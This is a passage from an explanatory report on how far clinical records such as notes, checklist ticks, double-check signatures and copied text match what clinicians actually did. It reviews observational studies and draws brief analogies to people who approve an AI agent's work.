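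For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside encounters on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. On these rounds, a senior doctor usually leads the discussion while an intern (a first-year doctor) writes the note. A senior clinician graded each point discussed. A "major" point, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery, was one whose omission would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge.

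In a 2020 study, Saul Weiner and others sent eight trained actors with hidden audio recorders to 36 doctors, who took them for real patients. Each actor played one of four scripted cases. The counts from the 105 visits come from the summary by Weiner and colleagues, the team that studied the veterans' clinics.

*Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* (Edwards, Bennett-Britton and colleagues, 2021) reports a narrower test, which used recordings of 295 consultations with 23 British family doctors (GPs). Safety-netting advice tells a patient when to seek more help, for example if she starts coughing up blood.

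| Study | Omissions | Unsupported or wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| Weiner and colleagues, veterans' clinics | 34 of 49 notes lacked some medical issue that the patient had raised | Nearly half the notes contained something the transcript did not confirm |
| Treloar and colleagues, ward rounds | 28.3% of 1,230 major points, 40.6% of 545 minor points | 4.1% of major points and 4.4% of minor points recorded wrongly |
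| Actors with hidden recorders | 455 findings in 105 visits | 181 findings in 105 visits |
| Edwards and colleagues, GPs' safety advice | Advice for 143 of the 242 problems where the GP gave it | Advice for 6 of the 105 problems where the GP recorded it |

The figures in the right-hand column measure different things. In the veterans' clinics, the reviewers read transcripts and did not use the video, so an examination that the clinician carried out in silence would not appear in what they read. They tried to allow for this by counting only information they expected to find in a transcript, but some of the unconfirmed statements may still be true. The reviewers thought templates probably contributed to these statements, since the clinics' software could insert generic examination findings into a note. They also gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, so an auditor who scores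 notes by general impression could easily be satisfied with a set in which almost half the notes contain an unconfirmed statement.

On the ward rounds, "recorded wrongly" means that the note contradicted the conversation. In one case the senior doctor wanted a urinary drain taken out and the intern wrote that it should stay in. In another, a patient who said she still felt nauseous became a patient who "denies nausea or vomiting". Treloar and colleagues worked from the conversation towards the note, so they would not have counted an entry about something that nobody had discussed. Their 4.1% is therefore no sign that surgical interns invent less than emergency residents. (The abstract gives 32.4% of major points as omitted, but this total includes the wrong entries.)

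Errors in the notes from the actors' visits averaged about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false entries per visit. These counts can't be converted to error rates because there is no total number of findings to divide them by. Using actors has a big advantage, because the doctor doesn't know which visit is the test and researchers can send the same case to many doctors.

Where the researchers counted both kinds of error in comparable units, omissions were more common. Older studies mostly show the same pattern. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed studies that had compared medical records, among other sources, with direct observation. In one of them, GPs in Nottinghamshire recorded 31% of the occasions when they had asked about smoking and 83% of the blood pressure readings they had taken. When they had not asked about smoking, they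 recorded that they had in about 1% of cases. Across the clinical actions for which Hrisos and colleagues could calculate support, the median was 86%, with a range of 30% to 92%.

The surgical interns left out minor points more often than major ones. In the veterans' clinics, 45 of 49 notes covered the psychosocial issues that the clinician had brought up, such as stress or food insecurity, but only 22 covered those that the patient had brought up. Writers seem to have recorded what they themselves thought was important. Individual habit also mattered, as the share of major points that an intern recorded correctly ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and interns with more months of experience did no better.

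The GPs' notes showed nearly the opposite pattern to the emergency doctors'. The GPs left out most of their safety advice, but when they did note some, it was on the recording for 99 of 105 problems (94%). A later study, *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026), also found more omissions than unsupported notes. GPs had noted the advice in 34 of the 53 consultations where they gave it, and only two notes seemed to describe advice that nobody could hear on the recording.

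The kind of entry probably explains much of this contrast. GPs mostly type safety advice as free text and can leave it out when they are short of time. The American emergency doctors had a standard list of body systems, a financial reason to complete it and a quick way to do so. Doctors tend to omit optional entries and to fill in expected ones whether or not they did what the entry records. The two groups also differ in country, specialty and what the researchers measured, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

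### Several problems in one consultation

The British recordings also come closest to showing what happens when GPs have more to record. Patients often bring more than one problem. Earlier research that Edwards and colleagues cite found that each extra problem lengthened a consultation by only about two minutes. The GP has to discuss, assess and record the problem in that time.

The GPs recorded the problem in all 156 consultations where the patient brought only one. In the 139 consultations with several problems, they recorded 92% of those dealt with first, 82% of those dealt with second, 70% of those dealt with third and 59% of those dealt with fourth or later. They wrote down the safety advice they had given for 51% of single problems, but for only 34% of problems raised alongside others. They also gave less safety advice as the consultation went on.

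A heavier documentation burden should produce this decline, but patients and doctors may also deal with the serious problems first and leave the trivial ones, which need less of a record, until the end. After Edwards and colleagues adjusted for whether each problem was new and whether it was acute, the odds that the GP recorded it still halved with each step down the order. However, they had no measure of how serious the problems were. Tiredness is an unlikely cause within a single consultation. The pattern fits a doctor who chooses what to skip, like the reviewer in *Queue & AI* who gives no time to drafts that look safe.

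The extra load led to more omissions. The study found only six unsupported entries, too few to show whether those increased as well. If GPs had been required to fill in a safety-advice field for every problem before closing the record, some would no doubt have remembered to record advice they would otherwise have left out, but others might have pasted in a stock sentence. Similarly, when the recruiter's employer requires a reason for every approval, the records have fewer visible gaps but perhaps more empty reasons that nobody can tell from real ones.

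In the veterans' clinics, Weiner and colleagues compared the quality of each clinician's notes with a rough measure of working speed, the share of notes the clinician had finished within 24 hours over the previous six months. They saw no clear pattern, but with 11 clinicians, only a very strong relationship would have stood out.

### Feedback from actors

Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, tried to improve notes without changing what clinicians had to write. They sent actors on 217 visits to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. Each clinician had agreed to receive four visits, but nobody told them in advance which patients would be actors. Between the second and third visits, each clinician received a report comparing the hidden recordings with the notes, and a doctor coached them by telephone.

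The researchers sorted each expected task, such as screening for depression, into one of four groups: done and recorded, done but not recorded, neither done nor recorded, and recorded but not done. The last group, which they called "fictitious", fell from 18% of tasks before the feedback to 16% after. After they adjusted for the case and the clinician, the odds of a fictitious entry, relative to a correct one, were 26% lower. Omissions did not change significantly.

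Notes were therefore somewhat more accurate with feedback, but the clinicians may not have become more careful writers. They also did more of the tasks the researchers expected of them, 56% compared with 46% before. The adjusted figure compares fictitious entries with correct ones, so it improves whenever correct entries become more common. A clinician who always records a depression screen can improve it by starting to do the screens, without changing what she writes.

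Schwartz and colleagues also had no control group for the notes, because they compared the practices with similar ones only on insurance claims. Something else that changed between the earlier and later visits could therefore explain the difference. All the clinicians were volunteers who knew that actors were coming, which may have made them more careful from the start and left less to improve.

After the feedback, the odds that clinicians left out a symptom they had discussed fell by 38% in the review of systems, the part of the note where the emergency doctors had done worst. The odds that they recorded a symptom they had never discussed hardly changed (6% lower, with a margin of error from a one-third fall to a one-third rise). Feedback seems to have helped clinicians record more of what they discussed, but there is no sign that it stopped them from recording symptoms they hadn't discussed.

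Two more visits with feedback and coaching would have cost about $700 per clinician, before overheads. That is a lot to pay to reduce fictitious entries by two percentage points, and the improvement in care is a better reason to spend the money. An employer could test the recruiter for less by planting errors in the agent's shortlists, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, because software can produce the test cases. The New Jersey results suggest that the recruiter might then catch more errors but still sign for checks she had skipped.

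## Signed checks compared with what observers saw

Researchers can verify a signature by watching whether the person who signed did the check, since a signature alone has no findings to compare with a recording. They have done this in operating theatres and on hospital wards, where staff tick or sign for safety checks all day.

### A surgical checklist on video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members are supposed to say each item aloud, so that everyone knows, for example, whether the surgeon expects heavy bleeding.

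Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the electronic checklist with video of 45 operations in one gynaecological operating theatre in Copenhagen. The hospital's version has 28 items and appears only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticks all the items on behalf of the team. The researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. On average, the nurses had ticked 89% of the items, but the researchers counted only 47% as done.

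The scoring rule was strict, so this result doesn't mean that nearly half the ticks were false. The researchers counted a check as missing if staff did it silently or at the wrong time. The video showed staff checking the anaesthesia machine and the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, but they announced each of these checks in only one operation. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in all 45 operations, but mostly too early, so the researchers gave credit for only 15 counts. An early count is a safety problem because a sponge can go missing afterwards, but a nurse who then ticked "count complete" was recording a count that had taken place.

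Some items can only be done by talking. The table shows five of the items due just before the first cut.

| Item | Operations with a tick | Operations where the researchers heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Planned procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Problems the surgeon expects | 41 | 31 |
| Problems the anaesthesia team expects | 40 | 10 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 43 | 3 |

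For the last three items together, the nurses made 124 ticks, and the video supports at most 44 of them (35%). Some of these conversations may have happened earlier in the day, and colleagues who work together every week may see no need for introductions, but a tick for an introduction that nobody made is still unsupported. The perfect agreement on the patient and the procedure resembles the emergency doctors' notes, which were most reliable about the body part the patient had come in about.

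In 31 operations, the nurse ticked almost everything in the first stage. In the other 14, she left out many items, mostly the anaesthesia team's. Five items, including the risk of heavy bleeding and the need for antibiotics, were ticked in all 31 operations and in none of the 14. The teams' behaviour is unlikely to have split so neatly, and the researchers heard anyone mention the bleeding risk in only two operations. Perhaps some nurses ticked the whole list out of habit while others ticked only what they could vouch for, but the study doesn't link the ticks to individual nurses, so this is a guess. The records were also sometimes wrong about whether the final stage took place at all. Nurses recorded it in 42 operations, but it appears on video in only 36.

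A shortage of time is a poor explanation for the unspoken items. The three stages together typically took about three minutes, and the typical patient was in the theatre for 2 hours and 41 minutes. Even if saying every item had doubled the time, the checklist would have taken only about 4% of the visit. Moments when everyone could stop and listen may have been much scarcer than time. During the first stage, people came and went while each profession prepared its own equipment, and the gynaecologists took part in that stage in only two of the 45 operations.

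That study covered one theatre in one hospital, and the staff knew about the cameras. A larger study avoided both problems but did not compare individual records with what happened. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), members of the operating staff at ten hospitals secretly observed 854 operations. In an earlier survey, more than 90% of responding Colorado hospitals had reported using the checklist. The observers saw teams confirm the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of operations, but introduce themselves in only 30% and discuss blood loss in 19%. Biffl and colleagues also cite a study of five British hospitals, where audits showed that teams used the checklist in 95% of operations but observers saw them share all the required information in only 55%.

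Inaccurate ticks also make it harder to find out whether the checklist works. Hospitals in Ontario reported using it in nearly every operation, yet deaths and complications did not fall after they adopted it. Some commentators blamed poor use of the checklist, but Biffl and colleagues point out that the more favourable studies could have been misleading instead. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from records that show almost complete use everywhere, because those records don't distinguish teams that held the conversation from teams that only ticked the boxes.

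### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells her something that could influence her, such as the drug's name or the expected dose.

Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop making double-checks compulsory. She is campaigning for this change, but her main evidence is a detailed study her own team published in 2021. At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and noted how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's chart to look for errors.

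Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses did one for 36 of them, or 1.0%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. An auditor who counted second signatures would probably have concluded that more than 90% of the doses complied with the policy.

The required checks made no clear difference to safety. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the nurses and the circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, where a figure below 1 means fewer errors with a double-check. The 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with anything from a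 useful reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to a slight increase. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double-check, so the comparison group was small. Nurses did just 36 independent checks, too few to show whether the policy would have worked if they had followed it.

Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding her. The researchers estimated that required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

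### When nurses choose to check

Policy left the double-check optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416 of them. The reviewer found 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 per 100 without. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Almost all of these checks were also primed, so independence can't explain the lower error rate.

One explanation is that nurses who ask for help are unsure of something, such as the dose, and work it out with a colleague, while nurses who are following a rule may only need a signature. Dose errors account for much of the difference, at 17 per 100 doses with an optional check and 29 without. Westbrook wants nurses to decide for themselves when a second check is worthwhile.

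Another explanation is that the nurses chose to double-check in easier conditions. They did so more often after 6 p.m. and when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who isn't rushed may make fewer mistakes even without a colleague's check. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including these two, but they can't have captured everything about a shift. The nurses' choices could also have hidden some of the benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, and so were nurses giving medicine other than by mouth. If those doses were riskier than the adjustment allowed for, the checks prevented more errors than the researchers estimated.

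The evidence that choice matters is also statistically weak. A significant result for optional checks and a nonsignificant one for required checks don't show that the two differ. Dividing 0.71 by 0.89 gives a ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 1.21 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The medicines differed too, because the policy exempted mainly lower-risk ones such as creams and vitamins. A check may plausibly work better when the nurse wants it, but to establish that, researchers would have to randomize whether each check was required or optional for the same medicines.

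### What a real second check can catch

Westbrook's team has since tested independent checks in a simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Pairs of nurses who checked independently caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses who checked alone. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better in pairs, catching 83% compared with 63% alone. Among less experienced nurses, pairs caught 67% and single nurses 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

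Westbrook's article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to catch an error when they worked in pairs, but it leaves out the overall benefit. The 10% seems to refer to the first nurse in each pair, who may put in less effort because she knows a colleague will look too. The pair can still catch more errors than one nurse alone, so the trial supports independent checks by experienced nurses more than the article suggests. But the nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do such checks on a busy ward, which fits the 1% that observers saw in Sydney.

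Nurses can also carry out a check and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked the drug, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and accepted it. In the other 15, they apparently had not checked that step. Two signatures would look the same in either case, but nurses who checked the step and missed the error may need more training or a more independent check, while those who skipped it may need more time or a reminder. Skipping is common even in exercises. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving an opioid, staff carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

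### Counting signatures and counting checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks and what might help. Many reasons were practical, such as interruptions, crowded medicine rooms, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses were also more likely to skip a check when they thought the medicine was safe, and some junior nurses didn't like to ask a senior colleague. At one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time. But they independently checked the dose calculation, which probably takes the most thought, only 30% of the time.

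Vague rules may add to the problem. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital organisations. It found that 63% required independence, but only 26% explained how to do the check or why independence mattered. Only 4% of medication safety officers said that staff "always" followed the policy. Clearer wording is unlikely to be enough, though, because the Sydney hospital had set out each nurse's part in a flow chart.

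Four studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues tested ways to get nurses to double-check more often. They counted different things, which affects what their results mean.

| What the hospital did | Before | After | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave nurses stickers to co-sign, with training and posters (US rehabilitation units) | 35% | 72% | Double-checks documented on insulin charts |
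| Retrained nurses and introduced a standard procedure (Malaysian neonatal unit) | 79% | 5% | Checks of drug calculations that hidden observers saw |
| Built the check into a pause before the procedure, with reminders and feedback (US children's hospital) | 0% | 90% | Two-person checks of the settings on drug pumps |
| Required independent checks, with barcodes and audits (Chinese hospital) | Not reported | 100% | Compliance according to inspections and nursing records |

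The stickers doubled the share of insulin doses with a documented double-check. Some nurses may have started checking more, while others may have been checking all along and now had an easy place to sign. The chart audit doesn't show how much of the increase came from each group. The Malaysian result is a reason for caution about training, since the checks almost disappeared after the nurses had attended lectures and received feedback. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of nurses available to do the second check and a reluctance to interrupt colleagues.

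The American pump project gives the best evidence of real checking. The project added the check to a pause the team already took, and the nurses caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. Catching an error shows that somebody looked, which a signature alone does not show. The 100% figure from China is harder to interpret because staff may behave differently during an inspection, and the accuracy of the nursing records is itself in question.

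Much of the research on double-checking has the same weakness. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found only three that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

A second signature shows only that someone with the right login was willing to sign. To confirm that the second nurse checked the dose, a hospital needs a result that she could not easily produce without checking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each nurse enter her own dose calculation and that the software flag any disagreement. This works only if the second nurse can't see the first nurse's answer. It takes more effort than a signature, so it makes sense only for doses where a mistake would be serious. The names logged under the EU's two-person verification rule and a click on a permission prompt don't show that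 anyone checked, either.

If few real checks lie behind a required signature, removing the requirement should do little harm. According to Westbrook, an American children's intensive care unit dropped compulsory double-checks for high-risk medicines, and errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months. By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that double-checked all drugs, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing errors. The units also reported their own errors, so those that reported the most may have been the most open about them.

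A more direct test is under way in England. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to remove the required second electronic signature for many medicines in six hospital services and observe how nurses give medicines before and after the change. It is a feasibility study without a randomised control group, intended mainly to prepare for a larger trial.

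### Required fields and filler values

A required field can cause a similar problem when nobody took the measurement that belongs in it. Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, studied a tablet program that guides health workers in Rwanda through consultations with sick children. The worker enters the child's symptoms and measurements, and the program proposes a diagnosis and a treatment. She has to fill in every field, although for some measurements she can tick "not feasible" instead.

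The researchers looked for unusual patterns in data from 20,085 consultations at 16 health centres. At four centres, workers had entered one particular respiratory rate (breaths a minute) noticeably more often than average. Children of different ages and with different illnesses breathe at different rates, so real measurements should vary more.

The researchers then observed 188 consultations at the ten centres with the most irregular data. Health workers skipped the respiratory rate in 43% of the consultations where the program asked for it. Their most common reason, given for 60% of the skipped measurements, was that the child's symptoms didn't call for it. For 28%, they said it took too long. Counting breaths takes a full minute with a timer, or about 15 seconds with an app already on the tablets.

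Karoui and colleagues concluded that some workers had entered a number without measuring anything, possibly so that they wouldn't have to explain a skipped measurement when the project's monitors visited. They also saw workers do this during the consultations they observed, although less often. The repeated values alone are weaker evidence, because a worker who counts for half a minute and doubles the result will record only even numbers, and the observers saw a few people stop before the minute was up. The researchers had no correct values to compare the records with, so they could not estimate how many of the 20,085 contained invented numbers.

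A made-up respiratory rate can do more harm than a blank. Health workers use the rate to tell severe respiratory infections from mild ones, and the program uses an invented rate as if it were real when it proposes a treatment. If the worker ticks "not feasible", the program at least prompts them to record whether the child's breathing looks fast.

The "not feasible" box let workers skip a measurement honestly, but using it could mean an awkward conversation later, while nobody questioned a plausible number. Karoui and colleagues considered making workers type a justification whenever they skipped a measurement, but advised caution because this could lead to even more false values. An employer that requires the recruiter to type a reason for every approval could also let her mark an approval as "not reviewed" without getting into trouble. Whoever read her records would then have better grounds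 to believe the reasons she did type.

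## Copied notes and dismissed alerts in routine hospital data

Filming operations and shadowing nurses is expensive, so most studies that do it are small. Hospital software already stores millions of notes and logs how clinicians respond to its warnings. Researchers can use these data to see how record-keeping changes as the load grows, which few of the studies of recordings and signatures could do. But the data alone don't show whether the records are accurate, because a sentence that a doctor repeated may still have been true, and a warning that a doctor dismissed may have been useless. Researchers have to check the entries against other evidence to measure accuracy, and far fewer studies have done that.

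### How researchers detect copied text

In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) used a program to search patients' notes for repeated runs of ten consecutive words, which seldom match by chance. The program moved through each note one word at a time and compared each ten-word run with the earlier text of the same note and with the patient's earlier notes, whoever wrote them. If it found a match, it marked all ten words as duplicated.

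For an invented example, suppose Monday's note reads "Patient has a feeding tube in place and is tolerating feeds well overnight". Tuesday's reads "Patient has a feeding tube in place and is tolerating feeds poorly since midnight". Tuesday's 14 words contain five runs of ten:

| Run | Words | In Monday's note? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient has a feeding tube in place and is tolerating | Yes |
| 2 | has a feeding tube in place and is tolerating feeds | Yes |
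| 3 | a feeding tube in place and is tolerating feeds poorly | No |
| 4 | feeding tube in place and is tolerating feeds poorly since | No |
| 5 | tube in place and is tolerating feeds poorly since midnight | No |

The two matches cover the first 11 words, so the program marks 79% of the sentence as duplicated. That figure is the same whether the tube is still in place and the note is correct, or a nurse took it out on Monday evening and the copied part is false. The program also misses paraphrases and isolated copies of fewer than ten words.

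Steinkamp and colleagues looked for duplicated text in 104 million notes about almost two million patients, all those written by staff at one Pennsylvania health system about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Doctors, nurses and therapists all repeated text, and 46% of the duplicated text came from a note by someone else. A doctor who sees ten patients with records of median length has about 43,000 words to read, many of them repeats.

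The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but some of this rise may come from the method. The collection begins in January 2015, so the first notes had few earlier notes to be compared with. The hospitals also changed their inpatient record software in 2017.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found a slower rise. It avoided the first problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note about that patient. Between 2009 and 2018, the median share of repeated text in outpatient notes at a university medical centre in Portland, Oregon, rose from 47.9% to 58.8%, and the median note grew from 401 words to 642.

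The Portland software also tracked how each character got into a note. In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text and pasted 14.7%, and templates supplied the other 55.9%. Much of the repetition therefore probably came from templates that insert the same words at each visit, which a ban on pasting would not change. Rule and colleagues add that long, repetitive notes are not harmful in themselves and should be judged by whether they help or hinder the people who use them.

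### Why clinicians copy, and how errors spread

Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to badly designed software. Most record systems require each author to write a new document for every visit or day in hospital. Some facts stay relevant for years, such as the reason a patient stopped taking a drug. If nobody copies such a fact into newer notes, it remains only in old ones that few people have time to open.

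The paper calls this second hazard "scatter" and measures it by the number of notes a reader must open to find 500 words of new text. Notes of telephone calls contain little duplication but average only 42 new words each, so the reader needs about 12 of them. A hospital admission note averages 798 new words, so one is more than enough. Daily progress notes also have low scatter, but only because clinicians keep copying the important facts into the latest one. The paper therefore warns administrators against banning copying outright, and recommends shared documents that clinicians edit in place, with a history of every change. Its listed affiliations include two companies, River Records and TrekIT Health, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular product.

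Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians at the Portland centre for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. The clinicians gave similar reasons for copying, saying that it saved time and helped colleagues follow a patient's care from day to day. Copying can also improve accuracy, because a doctor who pastes a radiologist's report can't misquote it. But all 22 acknowledged that copying can add errors, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially when they were busy.

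Copying can also multiply a mistake. Suppose a doctor records a penicillin allergy that belongs to another patient, and the team copies it forward every day until it appears in seven notes. Someone who spots the mistake can correct today's note, but the other six will still list the allergy. If nobody spots it, a later reader may take seven matching entries, perhaps under several names, for seven separate confirmations, even though nobody has asked the patient since the first day. The repetition could also mislead a model trained on the notes. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread until nobody can correct them all.

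The defence of copying notes and the objection to it mostly concern different kinds of fact. A patient's blood group is still correct when it is copied into later notes, but "stopping antibiotics today" is out of date the next day. The share of duplicated text in a hospital's notes doesn't show which kind of fact staff are copying.

### Workload, copying and errors in intensive care

In an intensive care unit, facts go out of date quickly. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined workload, copying and errors together in 60,127 daily notes from one such unit, again in Portland. Between 2017 and 2022, the median note by a resident grew by 21%, from 9,196 characters to 11,092. The copied share rose from 42% to 56%, and the typed share halved from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors wrote much shorter notes, and their copied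 share stayed at 5%.

As a stand-in for documentation burden, the researchers counted the notes a resident wrote each day and placed the count between that resident's own lightest and heaviest days. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Compared with the resident's burden that day | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Length of the note | 0.86 |
| Share of text from templates | 0.23 |
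| Share of copied text | 0.07 |
| Share of typed text | −0.21 |

Residents wrote longer notes when they had more of them to write. Longer notes would normally take more time, so busy residents may have typed less and let the software fill the page. However, a correlation of 0.86 is surprisingly high for single notes, whose length must also depend on how ill the patient is. The total length of everything a resident wrote that day would produce such a figure almost automatically, but the paper describes its measure as the length of a note. The correlation between workload and copying is tiny, and statistically significant only because there were so many notes. One doctor interviewed by Corby and colleagues reported copying more on busy days, but the effect was hardly visible in this unit.

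To count errors, one reviewer checked 173 residents' notes from 2022. The software highlighted the copied text and hid the rest. The reviewer compared the copied text with orders, scans, test results and the log of drugs given, and found 521 errors, about three per note. Only 24 notes had none. Grattan and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups:

- **Omissions (320).** The patient was on an antibiotic, for example, but the plan did not mention it.
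- **Errors of commission (143).** One note said that the team was withholding a sedating drug that nurses were still giving.
- **Errors of timing (58).** One note reported that a patient's oxygen measure had improved and that the team was stopping a heart drug. The measure had since fallen, and the team had restarted the drug.

Timing errors were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text (correlation 0.22), less common in notes with more typed text (−0.18), and slightly more common the longer the patient had been in hospital (0.15). These correlations are weak, but each is in the direction expected if copying causes timing errors. The other two kinds of error were not significantly related to the share of copied text.

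These results give little support to the idea that a heavy workload leads to copying, which then leads to errors. If workload affected timing errors only through copying, the correlation between workload and timing errors would be the product of the two reported correlations, about 0.015, which is close to zero. Workload may still matter in some other way, because Grattan and colleagues report no direct comparison of errors on busy and quiet days.

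The total number of errors was not associated with the length of the note, which is evidence against a simple rule that more text means more mistakes. A quarter of the checked notes had fewer than 9,236 characters and a quarter had more than 14,899. If every line were equally likely to contain an error, a note of the longer length would have about 1.6 times as many errors as one of the shorter length. A difference that large would probably have shown up in a sample of 173 notes, although a correlation much weaker than 0.15 would not have reached statistical significance. The researchers also tested omissions and errors of commission separately, and neither varied with length, so there is no sign that longer notes had fewer omissions but more false statements.

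Almost all these notes were several pages long, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if residents wrote half a page. A long note is also harder to check than a short one with the same three errors, even though it has fewer errors per line.

The reviewer never looked at the typed text, so the study can't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. Some drugs counted as omitted may have appeared in the parts of the note hidden from the reviewer. The error categories also overlap. One note included "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two scans. The researchers classified this as an error of commission, but it was plainly outdated. If they classified other outdated text the same way, they may have understated the link between copying and outdated information.

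### Billing rules and copying on a surgical ward

*Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports direct observations of such errors. Over six months, a clinician and a sociologist spent about 100 hours with a team of emergency surgeons at an American teaching hospital and interviewed 15 team members. They saw a resident discover that his note contradicted itself. He had written in the plan that the patient's feeding tube was out, but the text he had copied from the previous day still had it in. He told the observer that checking and editing the copied text every time was tedious.

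People also knowingly left errors in place. One surgeon read a note saying he had closed skin with staples, which he never does. The statement came from another note. He didn't have time to correct it, and he didn't tell the author. A nurse practitioner explained that nobody would read her whole note, so what she said on the ward round mattered more. If she is right, an error may do little harm that day, but it stays in the record for an auditor or another hospital to find.

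Lee and colleagues divide the clinicians into "passive acceptors", who rely on standard text and tolerate small errors, and "active editors", who correct them. Surgeons who normally edited their notes behaved more like acceptors on busy shifts, and acceptors began to edit when patients were complex or authors were inexperienced. This supports a link between workload and inaccurate records that the intensive care data barely showed. But the evidence is weaker, because it comes from what observers noticed and clinicians said about one team, and the study did not count errors.

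When the researchers asked why notes were so long, both groups blamed unclear billing rules. One surgeon had built the team's templates to meet every financial and legal requirement he could find, including a minimum number of examined body systems. He called the rules arbitrary and complained that a skin examination counted only if it was listed as a separate system. Another surgeon was fairly sure that nobody required him to record certain details of wound cleaning, but the hospital's billing staff believed they were required and sent him messages until he recorded them. The emergency doctors that Berdahl and colleagues observed filled in the same kind of list, often without doing the examinations it recorded.

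Uncertainty about a rule can apparently add as much text as the rule itself. The surgeons' template let them produce the extra text with almost no effort, but they still had to check it. Their work therefore shifted from writing to editing, which is easier to skip.

A ban on copying would not remove the demand for all this text. Grattan and colleagues cite studies in which hospital readmissions fell after a ban or restriction, but conclude that bans have not been a lasting way to curb copying.

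### Alerts that clinicians must answer

A hospital's on-screen warning, such as one about two drugs that interact, stops the work until someone responds, just as a permission prompt does. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one health system where 53,106 such warnings a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or slightly less than five seconds each.

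In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many alerts. Clinicians might get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they might become desensitised, so that the same alert works less well each month. The researchers analysed 1.3 million reminders (for instance, that a flu vaccine was due) and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

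Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (the share of reminders they accepted), after adjustment for other differences between the clinicians. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was five percentage points higher. Clinicians with more patients or more visits in a year did not have lower acceptance rates.

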